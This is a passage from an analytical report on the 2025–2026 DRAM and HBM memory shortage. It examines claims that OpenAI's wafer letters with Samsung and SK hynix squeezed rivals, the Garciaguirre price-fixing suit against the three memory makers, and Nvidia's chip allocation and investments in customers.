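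By this account, OpenAI had also asked for raw wafers that it could not turn into memory. Tom expected the wafers to sit in warehouses and suspected that a primary goal was to deprive the market of them. Anthropic, Google and others were catching up and needed memory. Buyers who learned the news on October 1 then bought whatever they could in case there were more secret deals.

Secrecy of that kind would answer Boudreaux's objection, because neither maker could have charged OpenAI for a squeeze that it didn't expect.

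In *Open AI's Memory Chip RAMpage Drives Up Prices Across the Economy*, Colville (2026) wrote for the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, that buying unfinished wafers might be a way of restricting supply by stockpiling. The institute's legal director, Sandeep Vaheesan, saw a possible case of predatory bidding, in which OpenAI would gain by making competitors pay more for memory than it paid itself. Colville also wrote that the order might simply reflect Altman's enthusiasm and a correct guess that memory would run short.

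Burch calculated that at 900,000 wafers a month, OpenAI would receive 10.8 million a year, while equipping 10 gigawatts of Stargate data centers with Nvidia's GB200 boards would take about 3 million. OpenAI therefore seemed to need less than 30% of the wafers. (The article's main text has 3 million boards using half a wafer each, or 1.5 million wafers, which would halve the estimated need.) Burch thought the most straightforward explanation for the surplus was that OpenAI was positioning itself for future needs, but also raised the possibility that AI companies wanted memory to be scarce so that people couldn't run models on their own devices.

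On Burch's figures, the 900,000-wafer agreements would equip 36 gigawatts of new data centers every year, while OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. This gap is the best evidence of overbuying, but it is even better evidence that 900,000 was not a real order. A firm that wanted to deny its rivals memory could have done so with far fewer wafers, and would have had to pay for the excess.

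### What the two makers knew

Tom attributed the claim about secrecy to unnamed people in memory manufacturing and distribution. Colville broadened it, writing that the announcement reportedly surprised both makers and that each claimed not to know about the other's deal.

The broad version is hard to reconcile with the events of October 1, which show that Samsung and SK were not surprised by the joint announcement. Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, met Altman and South Korea's president together at the presidential office. OpenAI's announcement followed that meeting and quotes both chairmen. Samsung and SK each published the 900,000 figure the same day.

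A narrower version could still be true. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project* reports that the chairmen met Altman separately for the signings, so each maker may have negotiated without knowing what the other would offer. But competing suppliers are supposed to negotiate without knowing each other's offers, and sharing their terms could have broken competition law. Both makers also had reason to suspect that OpenAI was approaching the other, because Tom mentions press reports from before the signing that Altman was talking to Samsung and SK hynix.

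More important, the letters left the volumes open. Even if one maker learned of the other's letter only on October 1, it could still consider it before agreeing to a price. Secrecy would have harmed the makers only if they had already committed themselves, and SK Group's statement indicates that SK hynix had not.

### Raw wafers or finished memory

Tom's Hardware reported, crediting Bloomberg, that the makers would supply undiced wafers (not yet cut into chips) instead of finished chips or HBM stacks. It added that the deal probably included several kinds of memory and that nobody yet knew who would cut the wafers. Tom, Colville and Burch all repeated the claim. In Tom's version, OpenAI hadn't even assigned the wafers to a type of memory.

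The companies instead described supplying memory products. SK Group's letter covers HBM, a finished product, and the group also said SK hynix would support OpenAI's GPU purchases. Samsung offered its range of DRAM products and cited its packaging skill. OpenAI referred to memory chips. Even Burch expected Samsung and SK hynix to make the finished components.

People most likely mistook wafers, a unit of capacity, for the product OpenAI was buying. Memory makers measure capacity in wafers, whatever they later make from them. *Samsung, SK form AI infrastructure partnership with OpenAI* (2025), a news report from the day of the signing, describes OpenAI's need as about 900,000 "wafers' worth" of DRAM. Korean reports collected in TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* predicted that much of it would be HBM. The Bloomberg report still leaves some doubt,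 since its source may have seen terms that the companies did not publish.

Memory makers print the circuits before they cut the wafer, so an undiced wafer already holds a particular kind of chip. A buyer could store such wafers but could not decide later whether to make them into laptop memory or HBM.

OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to deal directly with memory makers, because it was developing its own AI chips with Broadcom, an American chip company, and a company that orders an AI chip has to find HBM for it. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) relays Korean reports that Samsung is supplying finished HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, for the first of OpenAI's chips. The chip, Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026.

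### Prices before and after the announcement

Memory prices were already rising when Altman arrived in Seoul. Burch dates the first increases to early September 2025, when the storage maker Sandisk raised prices by 10%. Micron, which also makes DRAM, followed with a 30% increase within two weeks. Large cloud companies were settling their 2026 data-center budgets at the time.

Stocks were also low, and even Tom, the main accuser, named causes unrelated to OpenAI. He and Burch both explain that buyers had cut their reserves over the summer because American tariffs kept changing, and that Korean makers were holding on to old production machinery they would normally have sold to smaller firms. Tom adds that falling prices had given buyers another reason to wait.

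Prices rose much faster after the announcement. Samsung and SK hynix raised theirs by around 60% in the last two months of 2025, according to Colville, and Samsung then reported a 90% rise in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Together these increases would have roughly tripled Samsung's prices. Colville attributes the rise partly to the letters, and Burch writes that the announcement pushed prices up further, but neither estimates the size of the effect.

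The competing explanation is other companies' spending. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts planned spending on AI-capable data centers by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet at about $650 billion in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024. An increase of that size would have strained memory supplies even without OpenAI's letters.

In March 2026, the market had reason to expect less demand from OpenAI. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* reports that OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts after they failed to agree on financing and OpenAI changed its capacity requirements several times. OpenAI also closed Sora, its video generator. Kotaku noted that OpenAI had not bought the DRAM and reported that the share prices of the three big memory makers had fallen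 14% to 21% within a month.

If the letters were keeping memory prices high, the canceled expansion should have brought them down. PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have hit memory prices* describes a drop in some retail prices but finds little sign of cheaper computer parts overall. In May, Fortune cited a forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise another 58% to 63% in the second quarter. This evidence is weak because one canceled expansion is small and other buyers were still bidding, but it suggests that the shortage did not depend on OpenAI's plans.

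Other buyers then made larger and apparently firmer arrangements. In July 2026, Kim announced $950 billion of memory agreements between the two Korean makers and American technology companies, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips*. SK hynix planned to supply $750 billion of memory over five years to companies including Nvidia, and Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum with Broadcom. Nvidia said its agreement secures a stable supply of memory. Altman attended the talks in San Francisco, but the article doesn't name OpenAI as a buyer. OpenAI may still benefit, because it rents many Nvidia chips and Broadcom helps make its own.

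By the autumn, suppliers had little memory left to sell. Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* that Samsung had five-year contracts for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM. SK hynix considered its output through 2029 effectively accounted for.

Altman flew back to South Korea on October 30, 2026. The next day he met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of its chip business, and had lunch with Chey and SK hynix executives. Samsung called its meeting a seminar on how AI would change companies. The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026) mentions HBM only to say that observers thought he might have discussed it with SK. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* notes that Altman brought OpenAI's vice president of hardware and left without announcing a memory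 deal.

Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, nevertheless describes securing enough memory and paying for data centers as the two main problems Altman faced on the trip. Jie also writes that the 900,000 figure "was a production target, not a binding order." Thirteen months after the letters, OpenAI did not appear to have cornered the market.

### Whether an announcement alone can raise rivals' costs

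If OpenAI could frighten other buyers into bidding up memory prices just by announcing a large number of wafers, it would not have to buy surplus memory. It could then raise prices at no cost to itself, as in Salop and Scheffman's basic model.

The mechanism is plausible. Tom describes purchasing managers who heard about two huge deals, concluded that their suppliers would not warn them about the next one, and placed orders early. They only had to believe that a binding contract was coming to be afraid. With so little memory in reserve, their orders could then cause the shortage they feared.

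But OpenAI also has to buy memory, and it had no known contract locking in the old price. The memory makers had not even agreed on volumes. Anyone planning to corner the market would quietly sign binding contracts before announcing them. OpenAI announced its ambitions first, which gave every supplier a reason to charge it more.

An option to buy at the old price would have changed this, because OpenAI could have exercised it if prices rose and walked away if they fell, at no cost in either case. But the makers would have had to give that option away just before the biggest price rise in their history, and a letter that leaves volumes to later discussion does not grant one. Suppliers gained immediately, as Boudreaux would have predicted. SK hynix's shares rose more than 8% the day after the signing.

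OpenAI appears to have suffered from the shortage. In March 2026 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory as the current bottleneck in building AI infrastructure (Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026)). Altman predicted in October that memory makers would each generate about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year, some of it from OpenAI. Neither statement shows what OpenAI pays, and executives have reasons to complain about suppliers, but both statements suggest that OpenAI had not locked in cheap memory.

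Higher memory prices could help OpenAI compete with models run on home computers, even if its own contracts gave it no discount. Suppose a home computer needs 32 gigabytes of memory to run a model for one person, while a server with 1,000 gigabytes serves 200 people, or 5 gigabytes each. If memory rises by $10 a gigabyte, the home user pays $320 more and the server's owner pays $50 more per user. OpenAI would have the same kind of advantage as the mechanized coal producer. Burch's hypothesis depends on this version of the accusation.

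Altman has made a similar argument himself, on grounds of efficiency. On a podcast released shortly before the October trip, he called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers. *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026) reports his complaint that people barely use it. His reasoning, as Sozinov summarizes it in *"Quite terrible": Sam Altman says PCs waste the world's limited DRAM supply*, is that memory in a data center can serve users around the clock. After a backlash, Altman said he wanted the world to have "tons of memory", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*.

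These remarks show that Altman thinks data centers are a better place for scarce memory, as one would expect from someone who sells access to models that run there. He made them a year after the letters and did not explain why OpenAI had signed the letters. Raising memory prices to discourage people from running models at home would also be a poor strategy against the competitors that most worried OpenAI. Google and Anthropic also serve users from data centers, so higher memory prices would raise their costs about as much as OpenAI's, and they would share any business from people who gave up on running models at home.

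The stated aim of the letters was also to get Samsung and SK hynix to build capacity faster. New factories would eventually lower the price of memory for everyone, which a company trying to keep memory scarce would not want. Such a company could still hope to profit in the years before the factories opened.

### The checklist applied

OpenAI controlled little of the memory supply. The letters gave it no wafers, and it uses memory mostly through the chips it rents. It was using roughly 11% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, and a smaller share of all DRAM. A buyer of that size can still affect the price when every maker is close to capacity, though OpenAI's announcement may have had more influence than its purchases.

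OpenAI's large rivals, at least, had alternatives. Nothing in the published statements barred Samsung or SK hynix from selling to others, and Micron took no part in the agreements. Nvidia and Broadcom reached agreements of their own within ten months. Small computer makers did much worse. In November 2025, one was told that the memory it had ordered would arrive in December 2026. But these companies were competing with the whole AI industry for supplies, and few of them are OpenAI's rivals.

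OpenAI has made no known purchase under the letters, so it has not visibly sacrificed profit. This is a serious obstacle to Vaheesan's suggestion of predatory bidding. Neither the Weyerhaeuser standard nor Salop's more lenient one fits a company that only announced what it might buy. Even if the announcement raised prices, the law on overbuying might not cover it.

None of OpenAI's accusers identified a warehouse or a delivery of memory, and the stockpile Tom's described was a prediction. The memory that Samsung is reportedly supplying goes into working chips. In September 2026, OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked the capacity to serve them. If it had been hoarding memory, it would have had good reason to use it then, though a shortage of processors or electricity could also explain the pause.

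The effect on OpenAI's own customers is harder to judge. Higher memory prices should eventually make AI services more expensive, or at least slow the fall in their price. But every developer faces that cost, and memory prices were rising before the letters. The clearest losses were to people buying phones and computers, and OpenAI gains from those losses only if they lead these buyers to switch to its services.

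Innocent explanations fit at least as well as foreclosure. OpenAI expected demand to grow enormously, would soon need HBM for its own chips, feared a shortage that later occurred, and had an interest in persuading manufacturers to expand and investors to pay for it. Its changing plans for Abilene suggest that its forecasts were unreliable. An overconfident forecast explains the target's impossible size better than a plan to foreclose rivals does, because foreclosure would have required actual wafers.

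Several documents could overturn this judgment. The letters would show whether OpenAI received a price, a right of first refusal or a promise that the makers would limit sales to others. Any later supply contracts would show what OpenAI pays compared with Google or Anthropic, and delivery records would show whether unfinished wafers ever left a factory. The makers' internal messages from September 2025 would show what each knew about the other. OpenAI's own forecasts from that summer would be the most important evidence, because they would show whether it planned to use 900,000 wafers a month in data centers or chose the number for its effect on other buyers. A competition authority could demand all of these, but Colville reported in February 2026 that none had announced an investigation.

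## Memory makers' shift to AI memory and the price-fixing suits

Since 2023, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have moved wafer capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and ordinary DRAM has become scarce and expensive. In June 2026 a group of American consumers and small businesses sued the three companies, alleging that they had agreed to restrict supply. The companies deny it.

This case concerns sellers, whereas OpenAI's critics accused a buyer. A memory maker can profit from a shortage without weakening its customers, because it collects the higher price itself. (Samsung is a partial exception, since it also sells phones and computers, and more expensive memory raises its competitors' costs.) The suit therefore alleges collusion rather than foreclosure. The makers' supply contracts can still shut buyers out, whether or not the makers colluded.

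### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes more wafers

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation of HBM, used about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. DDR5 is the current standard memory for PCs and servers. Micron expected the ratio to be higher for HBM4, the next generation.

An HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip that stores the same amount because it needs room for thousands of vertical connections through the stack. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one faulty layer can ruin all the others. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of being added without a fault, about 78% of finished stacks would work.

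Suppose the makers process 100 wafers a month, and each wafer yields either three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM. With 10 wafers on HBM, they produce 270 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM. If they move 15 more wafers to HBM, they produce 225 and 25. AI companies gain 15 units of HBM, and everyone else loses 45 units of ordinary DRAM, a sixth of the supply. Replacing those 45 units would take 15% more wafer capacity. At the 8.7% annual growth analysts expected for 2025, adding that capacity would take nearly two years, and longer if demand for HBM kept rising. Production processes that fit more bits on each wafer would make up some of the loss.

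AI companies also compete for the ordinary memory that remains. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) attributes much of the new demand to AI agents, which rely more on a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs). Data centers used to install about one CPU for every four GPUs but are moving toward one for every GPU, and each CPU needs its own DDR5 or similar memory.

### The long-term contracts of 2026

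Large buyers responded by signing multi-year supply contracts. Samsung told investors on October 29, 2026, that it had signed such contracts with 10 large customers and was negotiating with 10 more (박, 2026, *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*, in the Korean outlet iNews24). It added that phone and car makers, as well as AI companies, now wanted these contracts, and that it had finished its HBM negotiations for 2027.

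| Supplier | Buyer | Length | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Nvidia and others | Five years | $750 billion | Planned cooperation agreement |
| Samsung | Broadcom | Five years | $200 billion, including chip manufacturing | Memorandum of understanding |
| Samsung | 10 large customers | Multi-year | Not disclosed | Completed |
| Not named | AMD | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In force |

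The largest sums are in the least certain commitments. Gulf News reported that Kim, the presidential adviser, described the Nvidia and Broadcom deals as agreements to "pursue cooperation". The Broadcom figure also covers Samsung's work as a contract chip manufacturer, so not all of the $200 billion is for memory.

The five-year contracts reportedly cover 70% of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM, though Samsung's own statement about HBM went only as far as 2027. The two accounts would be consistent if the contracts set volumes and Samsung negotiated prices each year.

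AMD's HBM contracts may not fix the price. When analysts asked about the rising cost of HBM, AMD said it had long-term contracts with some suppliers and was discussing how to share the increase with large cloud customers. Industry observers assume that Samsung is AMD's main HBM supplier.

Contracts like these can squeeze other buyers even if everyone who signs them has ordinary reasons. Makers want assured sales before they spend billions on a factory, and buyers want assured memory. Suppose makers produce 100 units of ordinary memory and have promised 70 of them. If they shift enough wafers to HBM to cut ordinary output by 10 units, the contract holders still get their 70 and the open market shrinks from 30 to 20. Total supply falls by 10%, but buyers without contracts lose a third of theirs. Rising demand also squeezes these buyers, because all new bids compete for the 30 unreserved units.

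TechInsights expects long-term contracts to make DRAM prices less volatile. That is plausible for the companies that hold them, but a smaller open market may mean bigger price swings for other buyers. Those most likely to depend on the open market are small computer makers that can't commit to buying for five years and firms founded after the memory makers took those orders.

The contracts would look more strategic if a buyer had reserved far more memory than it could use or had asked a maker not to supply its competitors. Neither appears in the public accounts, but those accounts include almost none of the contracts' terms.

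### The cartel of 1998 to 2002

Between 1998 and 2002, several DRAM makers colluded on the prices they charged large computer makers, including Dell, HP, Compaq, IBM, Gateway and Apple. Samsung pleaded guilty and received a $300 million criminal fine in 2005, which TrendForce describes as the second-largest American antitrust penalty up to that time. Hynix (now SK hynix) and the German company Infineon also pleaded guilty, as Lilly noted in *Lawsuit alleges Samsung, Micron, and Hynix colluded to drive up DRAM prices*. By then, the Justice Department had charged three companies and five individuals and collected more than $646 million in fines. A later plea by the Japanese maker Elpida brought the total to about $730 million, according to James (2026) in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*. Some of the individuals charged went to prison.

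Customers also recovered money. Thirty-three American states sued, and Samsung and the Taiwanese company Winbond settled for $113 million in 2007. The remaining defendants later paid $173 million to the states and private buyers, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's case summary, *California v. Infineon Technologies* (2020).

TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty, but Micron received amnesty for cooperating with the Justice Department. Its cooperation gave prosecutors evidence from inside the cartel, which none of the later plaintiffs have had.

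### Why two later suits failed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't prohibit companies from watching each other and making the same choice, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. The usual example is two gas stations on opposite corners that change their prices almost together.

In a market with three sellers, it can make sense for each to limit output even if they never communicate. Suppose each maker sells 10 units at $10 and takes in $100. If one maker adds three units and the others add none, the price falls to $9 and that maker takes in $117. If all three add three units, the price falls to $7 and each takes in only $91. A maker that expects its rivals to follow will therefore not add units. Customers pay the same high price as they would under a secret agreement, but the makers have not broken the law.

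Plaintiffs who lack direct evidence of an agreement, such as a witness or a document, must allege parallel conduct together with "plus factors", which are facts that fit an agreement better than independent decisions. These allegations must make an agreement plausible before a court will let the plaintiffs demand the companies' internal records. The plaintiffs don't have to rule out an innocent explanation or show that an agreement is more likely.

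In 2018, indirect purchasers, people who had bought phones and computers containing DRAM, sued the same three makers over supply cuts in 2016 and 2017. According to their complaint, the price of a DRAM chip had fallen from $2.50 to $1.00 between 2014 and 2016 because the makers were competing for market share. Samsung began stockpiling chips in late 2015, without success, and reduced supply in the third quarter of 2016. Micron and SK hynix followed one quarter later, and prices rose by 350%. The plaintiffs also quoted Micron telling investors that "we'd be foolish to be the first ones to take capacity off".

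In 2020, Judge Jeffrey White accepted that the buyers had probably paid more for their devices because of the memory makers' prices, but he dismissed their conspiracy claim (*In re Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Indirect Purchaser Litigation*, FindLaw). A confidential witness had described Samsung leaking its plan to raise prices so that competitors would do the same. But the plaintiffs didn't allege that the competitors had received the leak, and they had accused the makers of agreeing on output, not prices. Samsung had also cut output alone and lost profits while the others waited. White thought this looked like a leader hoping for followers, and an attempt to start a conspiracy doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act if nobody joins.

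The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in March 2022. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Allegations In DRAM Pricing Case* (2022) lists eight plus factors the plaintiffs offered. The judges thought only one, the old criminal convictions, pointed toward a conspiracy, and only slightly. A company acting alone might also cut production during a glut. Trade association meetings gave the makers a chance to conspire, but the plaintiffs didn't show that the makers had used it.

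Direct purchasers, who buy DRAM from its makers, had brought a parallel case. In September 2021, White again dismissed claims against the three companies, finding that they operated as a legal oligopoly, according to Daily Journal's *Chip manufacturers didn't collude to fix prices, US judge rules* (2021). This was evidently the direct purchasers' suit, as the other was already on appeal. The direct purchasers dropped their own appeal after the 2022 ruling, according to *Making History* by O'Melveny, Samsung's law firm.

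### Garciaguirre v. Samsung

Seventeen plaintiffs from five states filed the new suit in the same California district on June 25, 2026, and hope to represent indirect purchasers generally. They allege that the three makers, with more than 91% of global DRAM revenue, agreed to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. In their account, the makers began cutting production in late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, and stopped making older kinds of memory that customers still needed. The plaintiffs say prices rose 697% over 18 months, to about eight times the starting price.

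HBM is central to the case. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the makers "coordinated a pivot to HBM". James's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* presents this pivot as the additional evidence that the earlier lawsuit lacked. In 2016 the makers cut output when prices were falling. This time, the plaintiffs say, they failed to expand output despite record prices, and the shift to HBM let them reduce the supply of ordinary memory while keeping their factories busy.

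Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had recycled claims the Ninth Circuit had already rejected and that allegations about the AI boom did not fix them (MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims*, 2026). They called the suit a "repackaged version" of the old one, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

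Judge Noël Wise refused on November 14, 2026. Her decision means only that the allegations, if true, make an agreement plausible. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) gives a detailed account of how she treated each one:

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Production cuts from late 2022 | Parallel conduct | SK hynix and Micron announced cuts three weeks apart, and Samsung followed about four and a half months later |
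| The move to HBM by itself | Not enough | The plaintiffs said that HBM was more profitable when the move began |
| Long-term HBM contracts, Micron's closure of its consumer brand Crucial, and no expansion at record prices | Suggests agreement | No reasonable firm seemed likely to do these things alone |
| Delayed or halted factories | Suggests agreement | Decisions about capacity are hard to reverse |
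| End of DDR4, the generation before DDR5 | Suggests agreement | All three decided in the same quarter, while DDR4 was in wide use |
| End of DDR3, an older generation | Rejected | Micron kept making it |
| Near-identical questions to customers in January 2026 | Strongly suggests agreement | The questions began years after the AI boom |
| Statements to investors and industry conferences | No help to the plaintiffs | The 2022 ruling had given such evidence little or no weight |
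| A market with only three large sellers | Neutral | |

The makers' formal answers are due on December 7, 2026, and the judge has scheduled a case management conference for January 12, 2027. Unlike the plaintiffs in the two failed suits, these plaintiffs can now seek the makers' internal records.

### Could each maker have done this alone?

The collapse in memory prices is probably enough to explain the production cuts of 2022 and 2023 without an agreement. SK hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won. Samsung's delay in cutting production fits independent decisions at least as well as a conspiracy, because a company that hoped to take customers from its weakened rivals would keep up production for a while before giving up and cutting it.

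The early move to HBM also made sense for each company because AI chip designers were paying much more for HBM than computer makers paid for DDR5. A maker that stayed out would have left that business to its rivals.

But by the second quarter of 2026, this explanation had weakened. According to TechInsights, ordinary DRAM prices had risen so much that HBM was selling at nearly the same price, despite costing roughly three times as much to make. With a three-to-one wafer ratio, a wafer of HBM would then bring in only about a third as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. A maker acting alone should have wanted to move some wafers back to ordinary DRAM. The plaintiffs similarly argue, according to TechSpot, that in a competitive market at least one maker would have raised output to take advantage of the prices, forcing the others to respond.

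There are innocent reasons for not switching back to ordinary DRAM. The makers had promised HBM to customers months or years in advance, and breaking those promises would have endangered their best business. They had probably agreed on HBM prices before ordinary DRAM became so expensive. TechInsights expects the price of HBM to rise above that of ordinary DRAM again and stay there for the rest of the decade, so a maker that switched might soon regret it. Or each maker may have seen on its own that extra supply would lower the price, as in the three-seller example. Holding back supply for that reason would be bad for customers but lawful.

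Several of the other allegations look less suspicious on closer inspection. Micron lost little by closing Crucial, which sold memory directly to consumers, if it could sell all its chips to data centers instead. It said at the time that it wanted to serve larger customers in faster-growing markets. Sellers that expect prices to rise also have good reason to avoid locking in current prices, which could explain why Samsung and SK hynix refused long-term contracts to major buyers of ordinary DRAM, as the plaintiffs allege. By October 2026, Samsung was signing multi-year contracts with large customers.

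The customer questionnaires are harder to explain as independent conduct. During a shortage, buyers often order the same memory from several suppliers and cancel what they don't need, so any maker would want to know what an order was for. That explains why all three asked, but not why they used almost the same words at almost the same time. One maker might have copied another's form without any agreement, after a customer passed it on. The makers' emails from late 2025 should show where the wording came from.

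The end of DDR4 falls somewhere in between. The makers say they left on different schedules and feared cheap Chinese competition. Judge Wise set aside the point about Chinese competition because it was not in the complaint, and a judge considers only the complaint at this stage. The makers can raise it again with evidence. If Chinese output was pushing DDR4 prices down in early 2025, the three companies could each have decided independently to leave within a few months of one another.

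Enormous profits don't show whether the makers colluded either, because the shortage would have made them rich without collusion. TechInsights expects the three makers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Their free cash flow in 2026, roughly $300 billion, would be about 65% more than in the previous ten years combined. Fines on the scale of the old cartel's would be tiny by comparison, so the makers have a clear incentive to collude.

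On the present evidence, ordinary business decisions explain most of the shift to HBM. The slow response to high prices could be due to either unspoken restraint or an agreement, and the questionnaires are the best reason not to rule out an agreement. None of this evidence has yet been tested at trial, and the plaintiffs chose what to include in their complaint.

### When new capacity arrives

The makers' best answer to the charge of restricting supply is that they are expanding production. TrendForce relays an argument from the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Micron, SK hynix and Samsung would have little reason to spend heavily on expansion, including in Hiroshima (Micron) and Yongin (SK hynix), if they were trying to keep memory scarce. The argument has force, but a factory that opens in 2028 will not lower prices in 2026. The plaintiffs' complaint is about the years in between, and they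 allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted some plants.

The schedules that the companies had given by early 2026 were slow:

| Maker | Site | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea, first factory | 2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, first new factory | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | Around 2028 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea, fifth line | 2028 |
| Micron | Idaho, second new factory | End of 2028 |
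| Micron | New York | Around 2030 |

A factory reaches full production well after its first wafers, because the maker still has to install machines and get customers to approve the chips. The investment bank Jefferies, which James cites, expected DRAM prices to rise another 40% to 50% in the third quarter of 2026 and 30% to 40% in the fourth, with no meaningful relief before 2028. Part of the new output will go to HBM, and the makers have already promised much of their output through the end of the decade. Buyers of phones and computers, who already pay more, will have to wait for relief until the factories produce more than the contract holders have reserved.

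## Nvidia's allocation of chips and its investments in customers

Nvidia has signed some of the largest memory contracts, and most AI developers depend on the chips it makes with that memory. Critics accuse it of using the shortage to keep customers away from rival chipmakers, and worry that it will favor the AI developers it owns shares in.

### Market share, margin and customers

Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on what they count. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a House subcommittee, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue at more than 90%. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (FitzGerald, 2026) puts Nvidia's share at about 85%. Both are well above Epoch AI's estimate of two-thirds, which measures computing capacity and includes the TPUs that Google keeps for itself.

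In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%. FitzGerald cites an estimate that a Blackwell chip, the product behind most of Nvidia's recent revenue, costs $6,400 to make and sells for up to $40,000. Margins this high suggest that customers have no good substitute, but they don't show whether Nvidia is responsible.

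Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in a quarterly filing that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to July 26. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these three may not be the firms that use the chips.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-center products from Nvidia in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That was 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue and 52% of its total revenue. Hyperscalers also rent Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies, and Nvidia counts its sales to those companies in another category, so these percentages understate its dependence on hyperscalers.

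### Who gets chips when the price doesn't decide

Nvidia has kept selling chips at prices that leave some orders waiting, instead of raising prices until orders matched supply. It told investors that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs.

Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips, charges $30,000 for each and receives orders for 150. At $40,000, customers would order exactly 100. By charging $30,000, Nvidia gives up $1 million, and the buyers it chooses receive chips worth at least $10,000 more than they paid. Nvidia can also turn away any one buyer without losing money, because another will pay the same price.

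This gives Nvidia a way to reward or punish customers, but the company may have other reasons to hold prices down. Customers plan data centers years ahead and want predictable costs. Very high prices would encourage them to design their own chips, and if the richest buyers outbid the rest, Nvidia would depend on even fewer customers. Its restraint has limits, however. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in February 2027.

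Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tries to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers who aren't ready to install them. The readiness condition is sensible, since uninstalled chips earn their buyers nothing. But a customer needs a building and a power supply to be ready, and Nvidia now helps selected customers get both. Its choice of whom to help therefore also influences who will qualify for chips.

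### Favored buyers and buyers of rival chips

Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, argues that Nvidia's shares in AI developers give it a reason to serve those developers first. She knows of no public evidence that it has done so. (Jing owns Nvidia stock and once worked briefly for a company that sells GPUs.)

The first shipments of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, went to CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They don't settle whether Nvidia favors companies it invests in. Ramzanali lists CoreWeave and Nebius among Nvidia's investments, and both are far smaller than the other three, so their early place looks like favoritism. But Nvidia also served Google and Microsoft early, even though they design competing chips. CoreWeave also installs new hardware unusually quickly, which would put it near the front under Huang's rule.

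The accusation that Nvidia punishes customers for buying elsewhere comes mainly from competitors. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal quoted Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip designer Groq, saying that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a rival. Nvidia's general answer to such complaints has been that it wins on merit and customers can choose whatever suits them best.

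Amazon is the best evidence for Nvidia's side. It has spent years building Trainium to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, yet it will install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). But Amazon is too large to punish safely. A small cloud company that orders a few thousand chips has much more reason to fear punishment, and during a shortage it couldn't tell a punitive delay from an ordinary one. Investigators would need Nvidia's delivery records to compare customers who ordered at about the same time.

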